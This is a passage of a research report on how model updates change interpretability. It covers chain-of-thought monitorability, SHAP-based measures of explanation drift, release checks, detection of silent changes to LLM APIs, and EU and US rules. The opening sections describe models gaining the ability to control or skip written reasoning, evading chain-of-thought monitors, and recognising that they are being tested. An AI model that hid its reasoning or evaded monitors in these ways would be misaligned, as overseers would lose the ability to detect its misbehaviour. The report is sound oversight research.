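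Small differences on individual tests are less informative because the scores also depend on the monitor, which was GPT-5.6 Sol for both models. The researchers reviewed one test by hand and traced most of the misses to mismatches between the monitor and the grader, not to hidden reasoning.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make written reasoning less reliable. One is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. The other is the ability to solve hard maths problems without writing any reasoning. The institute expresses this as a time horizon, which is how long people typically take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

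| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controllability, OpenAI (reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning, UK AI Security Institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% in OpenAI's test. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across leading models and called this reassuring for safety, but Astra does not show the same low controllability.

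These tests measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. The institute did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring in practice, and it warned that the maths result may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. It also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases.

The decline seems to have continued with the next version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

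### Why fewer alarms can be misleading

When monitorability falls, alarms can drop because the monitor misses more misbehaviour, even if the model behaves no better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Sol and Astra, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 57, a fall of 38%. The monitor's catch rate would have to drop by more than half to erase the difference, so Astra probably did behave better, but perhaps by less than 53%.

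The same problem affects counts of what a model writes about itself. Suppose one version recognizes that it is being tested in 40% of cases and writes this down in half of them, while the next recognizes it in 60% and writes it down in a quarter of them. The share of cases with a written mention falls from 20% to 15%, even though the newer version recognizes tests more often.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence. The internal readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of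 how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Lindsey noted that Anthropic's newer models can also solve more problems without written reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, notes that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities than before, but not strong enough to overturn its safety argument.

### Possible causes

One possible cause is training that grades the reasoning text itself. If a grader penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can earn more reward by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct pressure of this kind. Yet Astra's controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Pachocki also describes experiments showing that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase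 controllability. Avoiding direct grading may be necessary to keep written reasoning informative, but it does not seem to be enough.

Another possible cause is that newer models can do more in each forward pass, so they need to write less. Pachocki reports that base models with lower perplexity solve more problems without written reasoning, as do models with certain changes in architecture. Pretraining aims to improve prediction, so a company cannot easily remove this cause without giving up capability. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

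The jump in Astra's maths horizon is large compared with the earlier trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, projected that the horizon would double about every nine months, assuming no large change in architecture. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is 3.1 doublings, which would take about 28 months at that rate. The comparison is rough because the two organisations may have used different problems.

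It is still unclear how much of the jump came from Astra's architecture. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but it may still have contributed to the better results without written reasoning. The two abilities rose together, but that alone does not show whether one caused the other.

### Should companies protect written reasoning or replace it?

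OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes keeping written reasoning monitorable as a core research goal. The company's test results support this goal, as monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors limited to actions, and longer reasoning generally made them more accurate. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning should therefore leave readable evidence, although simpler misbehaviour may not.

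thezvi is more pessimistic, arguing that OpenAI should expect this kind of monitoring to have little value, now or soon, where it matters most. One result from the UK AI Security Institute shows that written reasoning can even make a monitor worse. In a security simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

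The system card gives neither a reason for the increase nor the number of records, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame also cites tests in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that monitors had missed when they saw only the actions.

The main argument for relying more on tools that read activations is that they can detect information a model never writes down. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to monitoring written reasoning. But these tools can become outdated when the model is updated, and even Anthropic's are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, the case for using both is stronger, because replacing written reasoning would mean giving up useful evidence.

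Customers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. In the UK institute's tests, OpenAI's public interface sometimes omitted summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long cybersecurity tasks. A customer's monitor that depends on those summaries could lose much of its evidence even if the full reasoning remained informative.

### What companies have promised to measure

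OpenAI says it is tracking monitorability closely and will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The statement does not give the limit or name the tests each release must pass. For Astra, the company reused an existing set of tests and three more from the GPT-5.6 system card, which made the comparison with Sol possible.

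Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, includes assessments of "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping". It covers one model and does not commit Anthropic to repeating the same measurements for every release. Repeating them matters because different tests can give very different results for the same model. Sol's controllability was 16.1% in OpenAI's test and 48% in the UK institute's, so comparing one version's score on the first test with the next version's score on the second would reveal little about how the update changed the model.

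## What should be checked and recorded at each update?

A company can tell whether an update changed a model's explanations only if it measures them the same way before and after. It needs a fixed set of test inputs and a record of every setting that affects the result. It also needs more than one measure, because each common measure misses some kinds of change.

### Measuring the change in one explanation

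Suppose a lender's old and new models both put an applicant's default risk at 38%, which is 28 percentage points above average. The table gives the SHAP values in percentage points.

| Feature | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Card balance | +10 | +12 |
| Missed payments | +8 | +14 |
| Income | +5 | −4 |
| Savings | +4 | +5 |
| Account age | +1 | +1 |

The prediction is the same, but income used to raise the risk and now lowers it.

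Rank correlation compares the order of the features. If $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

When the features are ranked by absolute value, card balance and missed payments swap ranks, as do income and savings. Four features each move by one rank, so $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$. This result does not reflect the change in income's sign. Ranking by signed values gives $\rho=0.6$, so a team has to record which convention it used.

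Rank correlation also treats a swap at the top of the list like one at the bottom, as *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out. Swapping the top two features lowers $\rho$ to 0.9 in a list of five features but only to 0.9993 in a list of 26. When many features have similar scores, though, tiny differences reorder much of the list and lower $\rho$ a lot. For this reason, *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), which compares explanation methods for text classifiers, recommends Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves. Here, the Pearson correlation is 0.72.

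Top-$k$ overlap is the measure that Matsuno calls feature agreement. If $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features, it equals

$$\frac{|T_k^{\text{old}}\cap T_k^{\text{new}}|}{k}.$$

In the example, savings replaces income in the top three, so the overlap is 2/3. The measure ignores the order within the list and everything below it. Adding a sign check doesn't help here, because *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines sign agreement only over the top features, and income is not in the new top three.

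A lender that cares about particular features can compare only those. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measures the share of pairs in a chosen set that keep their order. In the example, eight of the ten pairs keep their order, and card balance and missed payments are one of the two pairs that don't.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, convert the distance between two versions' explanations into a score called ERI-M:

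$$\text{ERI-M}(x)=\frac{1}{1+d\bigl(E_{\text{old}}(x),E_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr)}.$$

An ERI-M score of 1 means no change. The straight-line distance between the two columns is $\sqrt{2^2+6^2+9^2+1^2}=11.05$, which gives a score of 0.08. If the lender writes the same SHAP values as fractions (0.10 instead of 10 points), the distance is 0.11 and the score is 0.90. Cosine distance gives a score of 0.86 in either unit. An ERI-M score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure and units were used.

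There are also reasons to be cautious about the published results. On two of three datasets, random attributions changed less between model checkpoints than SHAP values did (0.60 against 0.84, and 0.44 against 0.56), so they scored better. On the third dataset, the reported change for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for a distance. Sengupta and colleagues themselves note that an explainer that gives everyone the same explanation gets a perfect score.

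A fidelity test such as Ozechi's can expose such an explainer. If $x'$ is the input $x$ with typical values in place of its top features, the test measures the relative change in the model's score $s$:

$$\frac{|s(x')-s(x)|}{|s(x)|}.$$

Suppose each feature in the lender's new model contributes separately, and replacing a feature with a typical value removes its contribution. Replacing the new top three features lowers the risk by 12 + 14 + 5 = 31 points, or 82% of the score. Replacing the old top three lowers it by 12 + 14 − 4 = 22 points, or 58% of the score, so the old explanation has 71% of the effect of the new one. Replacing three features chosen at random would lower the risk by 16.8 points on average.

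That random control is essential, and so is keeping $k$ the same. In Ozechi's fraud data, the top-ranked feature had 23.8 times the effect of a random one, but the top 20 had only 12.2 times the effect of 20 random ones. The test can still mislead when features are correlated. For example, replacing an applicant's payslip income but not the matching bank deposits creates an impossible input, on which the model may behave oddly. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation with the wrong sign can pass the test.

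Checks on individual cases can miss a change across the whole population. *FMMO* (2026) warns that a feature may contribute little to each prediction but have a large effect in aggregate. If a new model adds one point of risk to everyone in a certain region, region may never appear among anyone's top three reasons, yet thousands of people near the threshold could get a different decision. A team should also compare average attributions between the old and new models, both overall and for separate groups.

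### How much change is acceptable?

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) suggests thresholds for deciding whether an update is safe. For each case, the team subtracts the old attributions from the new ones. It then checks whether the cases with the largest changes in attribution also have the largest changes in output. A correlation above 0.6 suggests that changes in attribution accompany changes in output, so the team can proceed if accuracy improves and a person has checked a few cases. A correlation below 0.2 with sizeable changes in attribution calls for an investigation. An update counts as harmless if the attributions barely change and the overlap between the old and new top ten features is above 0.9.

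Under these rules, a lender that switched from payslips to bank deposits would need to investigate, because the attributions would change a lot while the output hardly changed. That is reasonable, because the lender's refusal letters would change even though the predictions would still be fine.

The evidence for the exact thresholds is thin. Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 pairs of models on three small public datasets and describe the thresholds as defaults, not universal limits. Some of their "cosmetic" updates made no difference to the model. One changed only the nearest-neighbour search algorithm. A perfect overlap in that case confirms that the code works, but doesn't show that the thresholds can be used to recognize a harmless retraining.

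A company can get better thresholds by measuring its own normal variation. Suppose the top reason changes for 2% of test cases when the team reruns the explainer on the old model, and for 9% when it retrains the old model on the same data with a new random seed. If the top reason changes for 10% of cases after an update, almost all of that change would have happened without new data. If it changes for 25%, the new data or settings probably matter, and someone should examine the affected cases.

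### A release procedure

The first step is to choose a reference set of inputs and keep it fixed. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) used the same 500 examples throughout fine-tuning so that differences in the explanations came from the model, not from new inputs. A measured change of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points with 500 cases and about 6 points with 100. The set should include ordinary cases, cases near the decision threshold, small groups and cases that led to complaints. Because a fixed set becomes outdated, the team should also test a fresh sample of recent cases.

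The team then records everything it would need to reproduce an explanation:

- the model's weights, training data, settings and random seed
- the explainer's method, software version, number of samples and random seed
- the background records themselves, not just a description of how the team drew them
- the code that prepares the inputs, and the list that translates features into reasons
- the serving engine's version, number format and batch limits
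- for a probe or SAE, its version, layer, token position, thresholds and labels

The system should store this record's identifier with every decision, so that staff who later investigate a complaint use the right model and background data.

Next, the team runs the measures on both versions and compares the change with normal variation. It accepts the update if the change is within that range and the new explanations pass the fidelity test. A larger change can also be acceptable if the new explanations are faithful and the new reasons make sense, but the team should tell the people who use the explanations before release.

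If an interpretability tool fails, the team first tries to repair it. It might reset a probe's threshold, use a matrix to rotate the new model's activations back, or retrain a fast explainer on the new model's outputs. It then runs the whole check again. The team must rebuild the tool if the repair fails or if an SAE lacks features that the new model uses. Until the tool works, the company can keep the old model in service, but it should not pair the new model with old explanations.

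Someone also has to read a sample of the explanations, because checks of stability and accuracy can miss a model that relies on the wrong features. Dhayalkar added a marker that revealed the answer to about 80% of the training examples. The models' reliance on the marker peaked at about the time their explanations stabilized, while their accuracy on clean examples remained high.

### Full checks and spot checks

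Running every test after every small change would be expensive, especially for tests that need labelled data or human readers. The evidence on retraining, probes and SAEs suggests dividing the tests as follows.

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| New base model or architecture | Full check; expect to rebuild probes and SAEs |
| Fine-tuning | Full check, including thresholds and feature labels |
| Retraining with new settings or features | Full check |
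| Routine retraining with the same settings | All automatic measures; people read a small sample |
| Quantization | Spot check and new thresholds for probes; full check for SAEs |
| New explainer version or background data | Full check of explanations, even though the model is the same |
| New serving engine, number format or batch limit | Spot check for missing captures, unusable values and changed verdicts |

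If a spot check finds anything unusual, the team should run a full check. Spot checks can easily miss rare problems. If an update spoils 2% of explanations, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of the spoiled ones. A team with many probes can test those with the highest predicted risk first.

Statistical tests can show that a change is larger than normal variation, but not whether it makes sense. A fraud analyst may know that criminals have switched to a new payment method, and a doctor may know that a new treatment has made an old warning sign less important. The data scientist who built the model is better placed to spot a changed random seed or a missing data source. A reviewer from outside the team should make the final judgement. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" in its guidance and says reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing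 in the organization to get changes made.

Sometimes only the customer can see a problem that an update causes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with linked systems from different vendors. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. When the first vendor recalibrates its model, the alarms can get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each vendor could still approve its own product, so the hospital has to test the systems together.

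### Detecting changes that a provider does not announce

A company that uses someone else's model may not know when the model has been updated and needs checking. If it is a scoring model that always gives the same output for the same input, the company can resubmit the same 100 stored records each day and look for any change in their scores. If an update changes 5% of scores, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 will change.

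Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, introduced a method in February 2026 that needs only the first token of each answer. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the tokens have scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the model picks the first with probability

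$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose the scores are equal and an update raises $z_1$ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too little to notice without a huge number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, it jumps from 50% to 99.995%.

To find such prompts, the program sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples up to five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes only three samples per prompt. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers still gives the same answer all three times 25% of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that all five prompts do this in the same check is about 0.1%.

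In tests on open models with known changes, the method had an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. It detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. The best competing method that also used only model output had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, once a day for 23 days. They found eight persistent changes, counting only those in which at least four days of one pattern were followed by at least four days of another. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a model with 14 billion parameters.

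The other seven may not all be new models. A change of hardware, software or hidden instructions can also break a tie, and the method cannot distinguish these causes or measure whether the change matters to users. The researchers also chose mostly cheap endpoints and monitored only those for which they could find suitable prompts, so eight in 53 is not an estimate for the whole market. The method fails when a provider hides the model's first tokens, as happened with two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

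An alarm is therefore a reason to run the reference set, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A customer without access to activations cannot retest a probe, but can check whether the model's answers are similar to before and whether any text-based monitors still work as they did. The customer can also ask the provider what changed and, if the contract allows, stay on a fixed version.

### EU rules on changing a high-risk system

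Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to make them transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output. The instructions for use must also describe any changes the provider planned when it first assessed the system. The article does not prescribe any particular explanation method, such as SHAP, or limit how much explanations may change.

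A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret the system's output, so an unplanned update that left them unable to do so could count as substantial even if accuracy improved.

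It is unclear when an ordinary update counts as a substantial modification. CERRE gives the example of a hiring system that a company periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, with small shifts in performance between demographic groups. In another example, a vendor replaces the language model inside the system with a newer version. Whether such updates count depends partly on what the provider planned for in the first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe future updates broadly. As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

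As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable. The rules for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for other high-risk systems start in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an overview by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections include Article 13 and the definition of a high-risk system, so the individual right to an explanation in Article 86 is probably delayed too.

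Companies may struggle to use the extra time well. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight legal, technical and compliance experts in Europe. Several said the Act does not make clear what counts as a sufficient explanation. Others said that few companies have staff who can use explanation tools correctly, and that SHAP is too technical for most users. One feared that companies would produce "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". A company could do this at every update by filing a new SHAP chart without testing its fidelity. The experts wanted clearer standards, rules for each sector and supervised settings for testing compliance. Eight interviewees, out of 50 people contacted, cannot represent European industry, but their complaint about vague rules fits CERRE's examples.

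### US rules for medical devices and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve updates to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device and, once the plan is approved, can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. None of these parts is specifically about explanations, so if a device shows doctors the reasons for a risk score, the manufacturer should add tests of those reasons to the protocol.

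In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7, its 2011 guidance for banks. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" only as one way to judge whether a model's design is sound, alongside others such as comparison with other models. It recommends that banks decide how often to validate a model based partly on how often and how much the model changes. It also recommends keeping an inventory of models and adequate documentation, and monitoring vendors' models even when the code is secret.

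Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from this non-binding guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It also announced a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including the generative models that the new guidance leaves out. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's analysis, still described that request as planned. When a US lender updates its model, the binding rule on explanations is still Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons for a refusal.
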